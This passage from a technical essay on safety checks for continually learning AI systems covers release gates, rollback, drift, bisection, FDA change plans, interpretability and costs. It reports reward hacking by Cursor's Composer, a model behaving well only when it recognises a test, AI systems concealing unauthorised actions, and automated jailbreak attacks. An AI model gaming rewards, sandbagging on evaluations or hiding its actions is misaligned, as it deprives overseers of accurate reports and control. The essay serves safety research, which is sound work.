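3. **Release it to a few users.** This can start with a shadow release, in which the candidate processes real requests but users see only the current version's answers. A canary release then gives the candidate's answers to perhaps 1% of users.
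4. **Watch.** The developer compares complaints, refusals and errors in this group with those of users who still have the old version.
5. **Widen or restore.** If the results are good, the candidate goes to more users and eventually to everyone. Otherwise the developer puts the old weights back and adds the failure to the test suite.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends most of this, including tests built from past incidents and automatic criteria for acceptance and rollback. A canary release to real users is a useful addition to the tests because a model can't distinguish it from ordinary use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there.

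Gates also delay good updates. The survey suggests strict gates for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) adds that a system with few recorded violations isn't necessarily a better learner, since its gate may also be rejecting useful updates. It proposes counting these rejected updates alongside the errors. Rejecting them can also make a system less safe, since CodeBot's gate, for example, might reject an update that would have stopped it writing insecure code.

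### What to store for a rollback

A developer needs only the old weights to put the old version back into service. To resume training as it would have continued, the developer also needs the optimizer state. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Training can restart without these averages, but its first steps will be different.

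The developer also needs a log of which data went into which update. Otherwise nobody can find and remove the examples that caused the problem, and training on them again may bring it back. Saving each version's prompts and tool settings also makes sense, because old weights may work badly with new instructions.

Storage needs can be large but seem manageable. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for training Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a full copy of the weights was one terabyte and that an optimizer step took five to fifteen minutes. At one step every ten minutes, saving a full copy after each step would take 144 terabytes a day. But many weights don't change in a given step, so saving only the compressed differences can take about 20 times less space, or about 7 terabytes a day. Fireworks built its system for compressing these differences to send new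 weights to distant data centres, and the system reconstructs the weights exactly. A developer that saves only the five versions a day that it might release needs about 5 terabytes a day for full copies of the weights, plus room for the optimizer state.

### Why the baseline should stay fixed

A behavioural gate can miss slow drift, just as a nightly comparison of activations can. Suppose CodeBot complies with 1.0% of the malicious requests in its test suite, and the gate rejects any candidate that is more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the current version. Some margin is necessary because scores vary by chance. Ten updates that each add 0.1 points would all pass, doubling the rate to 2.0%. If the gate compared every candidate with the original 1.0% instead, it would reject the fourth update.

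Small losses can add up over successive approved updates, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated this for software that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Their gate accepted a new version if it was better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two alternated, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. When the gate compared candidates only with the last approved version, the software consistently got worse.

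Comparing candidates only with the original version failed in another simulation, in which they improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. A candidate could lose much of what its predecessors had gained and still pass, because it was no worse than the original. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each candidate with every version approved so far.

They also limit how often bad candidates pass by luck. If each test wrongly approves 5% of bad candidates, a developer who tests five bad candidates a day will release one about every four days. Feng and colleagues give the gate an error budget, such as an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any fifteen rounds. Spread evenly, this budget allows each test an error rate of about 1.3%. In their simulations, the budget kept bio-creep under control and still let most of the useful changes through. The guarantee assumes that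 the patients stay much the same, but CodeBot's users will probably change what they ask for.

Comparing a retrained model with the deployed version can reveal damage that a standard measure of forgetting misses. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two planners, which choose a car's path, on seven groups of traffic scenes, one group after another. In the main set of 24 runs, none of the training methods measurably improved on the deployed planner in simulated driving. The standard measure of forgetting compares the final score on each group with the score just after the planner learned it. For one planner, PlanTF, this measure showed no detectable change because the damage, which was visible in a comparison with the deployed version, had already happened by the time of the earlier score.

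The choice of test mattered as much. One test, which takes little compute, measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took. By this test, PlanTF ended up better than the deployed version in 6 of 12 runs. In simulated driving, where the planner has to deal with the results of its own decisions, it ended up worse in all 12. A gate that relied on the first test could have released a worse planner in 6 of the runs.

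An average score can also hide new failures. One training method lowered PlanTF's average driving score by only 0.074, which was within the margin of error. But the new planner failed 9 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed one had passed, and passed 5 that the deployed one had failed. A gate should count newly failed tests as well as check the average.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor applied live learning first to Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and Tab shows why releases have to be so frequent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

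0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so Tab does best by showing only those with more than a 25% chance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But the training method needs reactions to the model's latest version, so Cursor had to release each checkpoint to get the data for the next step. In September 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. With this kind of training, a slow gate slows down the learning itself.

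Cursor's update cycle for Composer takes about five hours (Jackson et al., 2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs its test suites on the new checkpoint to check for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. One suite, CursorBench, scores the correctness of the model's work on coding tasks. Cursor also runs controlled comparisons on live traffic because they catch problems the suites miss, such as code that passes an automatic grader but feels worse to the programmer.

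Cursor improved Composer 1.5 this way using A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These results are about usefulness, and a coding assistant that gradually stopped refusing to write exploits might well improve on the first two measures.

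Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want. In one, Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls (requests to do something like read a file or run a command) on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how anyone noticed the problem.

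In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if this had continued, but Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor found at least one of the hacks by watching behaviour. Jackson and colleagues report no interpretability checks and don't mention a rollback. Cursor corrected the rewards and carried on training. This is good evidence that a company can run a continually learning product, and correct some of its unwanted behaviour, without looking inside the model. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because both hacks changed something that is easy to count.

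Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulated training, but also easier to catch, because users trying to get work done will object and each attempt becomes something like a bug report. That seems right when the hack annoys users, but someone who wanted exploit code and got it has no reason to complain.

### How many tests a gate needs

If a candidate's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all *n* safety tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so if the candidate passes every test, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. The bound is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. If CodeBot gets a million similar requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate still means 1,000 daily failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million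 tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users will ask. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps trying until some wording works.

Comparing two versions takes more tests. To distinguish failure rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts for each version is about

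*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so two equally safe versions will appear to differ in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 1% and 1.5%, the formula gives about 7,700 prompts per version. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce this number a good deal. In the best case, where the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and some others, about 1,600 prompts are enough.

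A fixed baseline also lets a developer detect accumulated drift without running enough prompts to detect each small step. By the formula, detecting one of CodeBot's 0.1-point steps, from 1.0% to 1.1%, would take about 163,000 prompts per version, while detecting the total change after ten steps, from 1.0% to 2.0%, would take only about 2,300.

Live traffic quickly supplies large samples of common events, but it is much less useful for rare ones. In 2025 Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a canary release to 1% of traffic would have produced 7,700 requests in under three minutes. If one request in 100,000 was for malware, the same canary would receive about 40 such requests a day, and collecting 7,700 would take more than six months. So for rare and serious harms, the developer has to write the test prompts.

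### Finding the update that did the harm

A developer who has kept the checkpoints does not need to inspect every update to find out which one caused a problem. The developer can find it afterwards by bisection, a method that programmers use to find the change that broke a program.

Suppose CodeBot has had 1,024 updates since the last version known to be safe, and the newest version writes malware on request. The developer tests the checkpoint after update 512. If that checkpoint refuses, the harmful update is between 513 and 1,024, and if not, it is between 1 and 512. Testing the middle of the remaining range halves it again, and since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten evaluations leave a single update. If each evaluation takes ten minutes, the search takes less than two hours, compared with about a week to test every checkpoint in turn. At five updates a day, 1,024 updates would cover nearly seven months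 of training. By this stage the developer also knows what to test for, and working that out is the hardest part of testing before a release.

Bisection relies on a single update having caused the harm and on the harm having lasted, so that every earlier checkpoint is good and every later one is bad. If ten updates each did a tenth of the damage, the search finds only the one that pushed CodeBot over the limit. If the behaviour appeared, disappeared and returned, the search finds one of the times it appeared, not necessarily the first.

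The tests must also be reliable. If each gives the right answer 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Raising each test's reliability to 99.5% brings that figure to 95%.

The result identifies an update, and the data log shows what went into it. The developer may still have to retrain on parts of that data to find the cause. Inspection might have found it sooner, or stopped the release, but a developer can trace the harm to one of 1,024 updates without having inspected them.

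### Official change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally gates changes to medical software. Normally a manufacturer has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

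The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these three parts. The guidance isn't binding. It covers software that updates itself, and under the 2024 text, a plan should specify whether every device will get the same update or whether individual hospitals or patients will get their own.

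Much of the 2024 guidance matches the procedure for CodeBot. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, on test data kept separate from training. It should set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not make the change. The FDA also asks what will prevent developers from learning too much about test data they reuse, and whether there are criteria for rolling back an update.

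In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of a patient monitor plans to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms without losing much sensitivity. If retraining achieves this, the manufacturer can release the update. In another version, the retrained model also gains the ability to predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer then has to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan included no way of testing it.

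Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans, has gone through the process. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of those 83 cases and the old one 34. The new version met the plan's requirement to show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either sensitivity or specificity. Ten points is a wide margin, equal to about eight more missed cases among the 83. The comparison was with the version the FDA originally authorised, so if later updates face the same test, the permitted losses can't add up from one update to the next. The old version remains in use for patients who lack the extra measurements that the new one needs.

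The pace is much slower than Cursor's. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, and the comparison appeared in July 2026. Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes a mathematical version of this, in which researchers certify a range of weights that keeps the model's required performance and training stays inside that range. Updates within the range would then not need to be validated again. A range that contains only the current weights is trivially safe but allows no learning, so the method is useful only if researchers can certify a reasonably large one.

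European law has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined in advance, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the AI Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. More fundamentally, a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out. CodeBot's developer could promise to retrain on users' reactions and to reject any version that complied with malicious requests more often, but couldn't say in advance what else CodeBot would learn from those reactions.

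## The case for selective inspection, forecasting or readable memory

A developer who can't say in advance what CodeBot will learn has options besides inspecting every update or relying on tests. Some researchers would look inside the model only when they have a particular question. Others would try to predict how learning will change the model, or keep what the system learns in text that people can read.

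### Using interpretability on particular problems

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the authors' team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for a near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks. The team now chooses safety problems on which its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress on proxy tasks that researchers can score today, in place of a goal they can't test yet.

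Their main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic measured how the model's activations differed between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations while the model answered, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure is rough because the subtraction only partly removed the evaluation awareness, but a deployment gate that relied on the original tests would have used a rate of zero.

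The team found this by inspecting one model before release with a specific question in mind, and didn't need to follow every update that led to it. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) adds that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering work contributed nothing to the result, which required only a single pair of prompts.

The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the kind of dictionary that CANARY uses. It looked for designs that reproduced activations more accurately with few features, but could not tell how much accuracy a safety application would need. Nanda and colleagues learned more by trying to put the dictionaries to use. They had predicted that a probe built on dictionary features would handle unfamiliar inputs better, and this turned out to be mostly false. According to Nanda, the dictionaries are good at suggesting unexpected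 explanations, but simple probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

This seems a useful guide for a system like CodeBot. The developer knows in advance that CodeBot should recognise requests for malware, so a simple probe is probably the best internal check. A dictionary is more likely to be worth using after something like the goblins, when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail.

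Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The team's main project had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

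One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what circumstances led to it.

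Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that use such translations. These monitors can catch problems that monitoring a model's outputs would miss, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

These monitors differ from per-update interpretability because they read a model's activations while it works and don't compare it with an earlier version. A monitor might flag a harmful plan in Tuesday's CodeBot, but that wouldn't show whether Monday night's training had caused it.

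Selective inspection works well with bisection. Once ten tests have narrowed 1,024 updates to one, the developer can train a crosscoder on the versions just before and after it. At the 200 million tokens per pair that Kassem and colleagues used, inspecting one pair instead of all 1,024 would save about 200 billion tokens.

The weakness is that someone needs a reason to look. Barez worries about the case where CodeBot still refuses every test prompt while its refusal signal is falling, and in that case nothing will trigger an investigation. A developer could reduce this risk by inspecting every twentieth checkpoint and comparing it with a fixed baseline. At five updates a day, the developer would have a chance to find any lasting damage within four days, but would miss damage that appeared and disappeared between inspections.

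### The defence of deeper understanding

Nanda and colleagues don't think that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the team's reasoning in a comment on the post. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers can rarely predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans that should produce results within ten years, they might never have developed the theories at all. Another commenter replied that the vast majority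 of progress comes from incremental work.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an undated essay, complains that researchers now judge interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals and so avoid the extra work interpretability takes. As a result, it argues, projects survive if they score well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay is also sceptical of tools that put activations into words, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the tool may invent thoughts that the model never had. It concludes that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

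Ngo is defending a way of doing science, which doesn't help a developer decide whether to release an updated model. But the disagreement matters for the strongest version of per-update interpretability, in which developers would inspect each update to show that it had changed nothing dangerous. That would take a nearly complete account of the model, because a dangerous change could be in a part that nobody understands. If the two laboratories are right that such an account is a long way off, this kind of assurance is too. Weaker checks, such as measuring a known refusal direction after each update, don't require such an account.

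### Forecasting where the learning will lead

Nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every change for every user. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to study how such systems tend to develop as they learn, and then predict what a particular one will do.

They describe a system by its behavioural profile, *b*, which covers what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as refusing certain requests. As the system learns, its profile follows a trajectory. Users have different experiences with it, so a million personal versions of CodeBot could follow a million different trajectories from the same starting point.

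Evaluators would first produce trajectories in a sandbox, a simulated deployment. For CodeBot, this could work as follows:

1. Start many copies from the checkpoint that the developer plans to release.
2. Put each copy through a long series of sessions. In some, evaluators choose the inputs, including attacks. In others, simulated programmers react to what CodeBot does, or CodeBot chooses its own next step.
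3. Let each copy learn from the feedback just as it would in deployment.
4. At regular intervals, pause the learning, test the copy's capabilities and propensities, record the profile and let the learning continue.

By simulating 1,000 programmers and 90 nights of training, the developer could see how many copies started to help with malware, how long it took and what had happened to them beforehand.

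These records can then be used to train a predictive monitor. Each training example contains the state of a copy, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators measured later. The trained monitor might estimate a 20% chance that one user's CodeBot will comply with malicious requests within ten nights. Its estimates should be calibrated, so that the predicted behavior occurs in about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance. The monitor should also raise an alarm if a trajectory becomes hard to predict or looks like the work of an attacker.

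None of this requires explaining the network's mechanisms. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to an existing model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. That case is much easier because the weights stay the same.

The forecasts would also help decide when learning should stop. Under gated adaptation, a system can't accumulate more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast. If forecasts for CodeBot are reliable for ten nights, it stops learning after the tenth night and resumes only once the developer has tested it again. A circuit breaker pauses the learning or rolls it back when the monitor can no longer predict the system's behaviour or detects a shift towards behaviour that the sandbox never explored.

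Forecasting could fail if small differences between systems grow quickly. Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but their long-range forecasts fail because they can't measure its present state exactly. Two copies of CodeBot might similarly start out almost identical and end up very different because one user rejected a suggestion that another accepted. In a simple case, a gap *d*₀ between two copies grows to

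*d*ₜ = *d*₀ × e^(λ*t*)

after *t* nights, where λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate of growth. If the gap doubles every night, a difference of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten nights. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely gives only about three more nights before the gap is just as large.

One remedy Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest is a contractive learning rule, which shrinks the gap between two copies that have the same experiences from then on. If the gap shrinks by 10% a night, about 35% of it is left after ten nights. But the effects of earlier experiences fade at the same rate, so CodeBot would also lose useful things it had learned.

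A system might also have several attractors, which are states it settles into depending on where it starts. For example, if a Hopfield network, a simple network that stores patterns, has stored the letters A and B and is given a smudged A, it restores the A. A tester who used only smudged As would never learn that the network also stores B.

CodeBot's users could produce the same effect. If it starts slightly strict, people who want exploits may leave, and the remaining users reward caution. If it starts slightly permissive, more people who want exploits arrive, and their approval makes it even more permissive. A sandbox that tested only the strict starting point would make CodeBot look safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a single trajectory can reveal another attractor, but safe trajectories can't rule one out, however many are tested.

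Sandbox results are still useful as statistics. The 3/*n* bound applies to independent sandbox runs as it does to safety tests, so if 300 runs all end safely, up to about 1% of similar runs could end badly. If a million users each had an assistant, that could mean 10,000 harmful assistants.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments with this kind of sandbox, and they leave open how serious both obstacles are. Forecasting also seems much more useful when a developer has too many updates to test individually. A developer with five shared updates a day can test each one, so forecasting would mainly provide a warning of slow drift. A developer with a million personal adapters can't test them all, because that would take a million rounds of tests every night. Testing 1,000 simulated users at nine points each takes 9,000 rounds, plus the simulated training.

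### Keeping what the system learns readable

Another way to make continual learning safer is to change where the system stores what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, points out that later experience can undo safety training in a system that keeps learning.

Nobody selects this later experience with safety in mind. The essay compares it to jobs that reward the wrong thing, such as those that bill by the hour, which can make people less honest about how they spend their time. An AI agent might also reconsider its goals while working on a problem, save its conclusions and spread them to other copies of itself through a shared memory.

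According to the essay, all of these risks are worse when updates are hard to read and unbounded, meaning that they let the system drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. The sequence therefore recommends text-based learning within limits. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can keep notes in text files that people can open and edit.

If CodeBot's note about a security tester turns out to be false, someone can delete only that note, whereas a rollback would also discard other things CodeBot learned recently. Developers can also filter the notes directly, so they can check both what the system was shown and what it kept.

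A personal adapter has only some of these advantages. The developer can remove it and get the original model back, but can't read it or delete one lesson from it. Being removable also doesn't limit how much an adapter can change the model's behavior. Bao and colleagues used small adapters to train models to comply with harmful requests.

One risk of text is that a system that keeps everything it has learned in a few files can copy itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. According to the essay, this is less dangerous than shared memories that nobody can read. Readable notes help only if someone reads them. A million users with ten new notes each per day would produce ten million notes daily, so another AI model would have to do most of the reading.

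Behavioural tests also become harder, because after several months an assistant's notes record a long chain of events, each of which affected what happened next. According to the essay, evaluators probably could not build an equally realistic memory before release. It expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be good enough for text-based systems whose updates are sufficiently bounded.

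The main objection is that text may not be enough. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that open-ended continual learning is impossible without changes to the weights. For example, an assistant might have to invent a new branch of mathematics and then build on it for years. It could write down its definitions and results, but it would have to relearn the subject from those notes in every session, whereas a human mathematician would get better at thinking about it. Eventually the notes wouldn't fit in the assistant's context.

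The sequence's reply is that an AI system may be able to do an ordinary office job without open-ended learning in Byrnes's sense. For example, an assistant can probably use notes to remember a company's coding conventions and its staff's preferences. This reply is reasonable for many products, but it leaves out the systems that would learn the most, which may be the ones that most need checking.

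Companies may also prefer to change the weights even where written notes would work, because this improves the product. Cursor improved Tab and Composer by changing their weights. The sequence proposes using text for the updates that matter most to safety and weight changes for other skills. In one version, a second model reviews which answers earned high rewards and rewrites the assistant's written instructions, which people can read. Effects like emergent misalignment may make the two kinds of update hard to separate.

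The sequence also argues that the choice made now could last. Once companies have built tools for searching, sharing and debugging text memories, a system based on weight changes would have to be considerably better to be worth switching to.

### What another year of work on per-update tools would be worth

Suppose a developer could pay an engineer to spend another year improving tools that inspect every update.

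If the case for selective inspection is right, most of the benefit would come from better tools for examining one suspicious update or checkpoint, and running them on all the others would add little. The case would be wrong if a tool regularly detected harmful updates that simple probes and behavioural tests missed. An engineer could check this by planting harmful updates among harmless ones, the kind of proxy task Nanda and colleagues recommend.

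For forecasters, the value of internal measurements depends on whether they improve predictions. If a falling refusal signal showed which copies of CodeBot would start writing malware a week later, a way to measure it in every adapter with little compute could be worth more than a larger sandbox. But if small differences double every night, even a tenfold improvement in precision would extend the forecast by only about three nights, and the year would be better spent on limiting how much the system can learn between tests.

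If supporters of readable memory are right, the year's work on inspecting weight changes will lose value as more learning moves into text, because there will be fewer changes to inspect. An engineer would be more useful working on text-based learning or on software that reads the notes. But if Byrnes is right, the most capable learning systems will keep changing their weights, and the inspection tools will be most valuable for those systems.

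## What each approach costs in compute, delay and staff

Researchers have reported costs for some of these tools, but often for other jobs, such as screening users' prompts, or for small models. Putting them on one scale takes some assumptions. Suppose CodeBot is as large as Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI with 501 billion parameters. Going by its full name, Beam-501B-A23B, it uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Reading one token takes roughly two operations per parameter used, or 46 billion operations. The other figures are these, and a reader with better ones can swap them in:

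| Assumed figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Useful speed of one GPU (the processor that runs most AI models) when reading text | 400 trillion operations a second |
| Speed of one GPU when writing text | 1,000 tokens a second |
| Length of a test prompt | 1,000 tokens |
| Length of an answer | 2,000 tokens |
| Price of a GPU | $3 an hour |
| Reviewing one alarm | 2 hours at $100 an hour |

One GPU then reads about 8,700 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about 10 cents to read and 83 cents to write.

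### Building a tool and using it

A probe takes little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed, whereas having a comparably capable second model read everything could double the cost of a service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that classifies the same prompts. They also tried a cascade, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only the prompts the probe is unsure about. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt and made slightly fewer errors, though the error bars were wide.

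*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token while Beam works. With 64 users at once and one extra GPU for the probe, Beam's output slowed by 0.6%.

Building a probe takes more compute. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on over a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts, and a language model answered several questions to produce each label. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the best. Each run fit on a single machine, but including very long prompts made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They mostly avoided this by designing probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

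Both teams built their probes to catch misuse by users, not to check updates. If an update makes a probe unreliable, the developer can keep the labels but has to run the labelled text through the new weights to get new activations. For a million pieces of text, at an assumed 500 tokens each, that would take 16 GPU-hours and cost about $48. If the old probe still works, running 300 test prompts through the new version would cost 3 cents. The cost of probing every update therefore depends mostly on how long a probe stays accurate.

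TRACE scores a weight difference and needs no prompts once its references exist. Bao and colleagues trained each reference on one GPU for 100 steps. Their full set had 16 references of each kind, but they found that four were enough for Llama and Mistral and eight for Qwen and OLMo, so a developer might need 12 or 24 short training runs instead of 48. At CodeBot's size, 24 runs would take about two GPU-hours of arithmetic if training takes three times as many operations per token as reading. That is a guess about scale, since they tested only much smaller models. Developers can reuse the references as long as they keep comparing new versions with the same trusted base model.

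Dictionaries of features take more compute to build, and the available figures are for small models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), training an autoencoder for the 2-billion-parameter version took 4 billion tokens for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 16 billion tokens for one of about a million.

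*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports compute use in GPU-hours for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what one part of a layer computes. Training them on a single layer took about three GPU-hours per run in most configurations, and training five transcoders on all layers took about 140 in total. The single-layer experiments took about 300 GPU-hours, so finding good settings used far more compute than a finished tool does. Tracing circuits, the combinations of features that produce particular outputs, took about 65 more GPU-hours. A single circuit in one case study took about three.

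At CodeBot's size, collecting activations on 4 billion tokens would take about 128 GPU-hours, or $380. Training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens, the amount Kassem and colleagues used, would require running both versions on the text, which takes 13 GPU-hours and costs $38. Both prices are minimums, because they exclude training the dictionary itself and a larger model may need more features and more text. The developer can keep using an old sparse autoencoder, but has to pay for a new crosscoder for every pair of versions.

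Behavioural tests can be reused on each new version without rebuilding, although someone has to replace prompts that have become too easy or have leaked into the training data. CodeBot would take 4.3 GPU-hours, at a cost of $13, to answer the 7,700 prompts needed to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%. A set of 300 agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, would cost $25, assuming 100,000 output tokens per task.

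Searching for weaknesses costs more than running a fixed list of prompts. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that adapts to the target model's answers. It got Beam to cooperate with half of 100 harmful objectives with up to 30 queries per objective, and with 84% with up to 256. CodeBot's answers to the maximum of 25,600 queries under the larger limit would cost about $43, and running the attacking model would cost extra.

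| Check | To build | To check one update | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on 300 prompts | Labelled examples, over a million in one case | $0.03 | May need retraining, at about $48 |
| TRACE | 12 to 48 short training runs | No prompts; a comparison of weights | New references only for a new trusted base |
| Sparse autoencoder on 300 prompts | $380 or more | $0.03 for the model's part | Still works, but may miss new features |
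| Crosscoder | Nothing reusable | $38 or more | A new one for every pair |
| 7,700 behavioural prompts | Prompts and a grader | $13 | No rebuilding |
| Adaptive attacks on 100 objectives | The attack software | Up to $43, plus the attacker | No rebuilding |

All the dollar figures in the table depend on the assumptions above. A thorough behavioural check costs about as much as a crosscoder, and a probe costs far less than either, so the figures don't support the common view that looking inside a model takes much more computing than testing it. Checkpoint evaluation saves computing mainly because the developer does it less often.

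Anthropic's use of computing gives a sense of how much a developer might be willing to devote to safety. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same announcement, describes the estimate as conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the computing used by safety classifiers.

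Suppose CodeBot's developer has 1,000 GPUs and uses the same share of them to check updates, which gives 1,440 GPU-hours a day. With five updates a day, each gets 288 GPU-hours, enough to run every check in the table several times. With 1,000 updates, each gets 1.4 GPU-hours, which is enough for a probe but not a crosscoder. With a million adapters, each gets about five GPU-seconds, in which CodeBot can read about 45 prompts. Running the full 300 prompts on every adapter would take around 9,600 GPU-hours, or 40% of the developer's daily total.

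### How long a harmful update stays live

A check can block a release until it finishes, or it can run while people use the new weights. The second option adds no delay but exposes users to any faults the check hasn't yet found.

Suppose each update goes live at once and the developer tests every *k* updates. A harmful update is equally likely to arrive anywhere in the cycle, so on average it waits about half a cycle for the next test. If updates are *d* hours apart, testing takes *T* hours and rolling back takes *R* hours, then

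average exposure ≈ (*k*/2) × *d* + *T* + *R*

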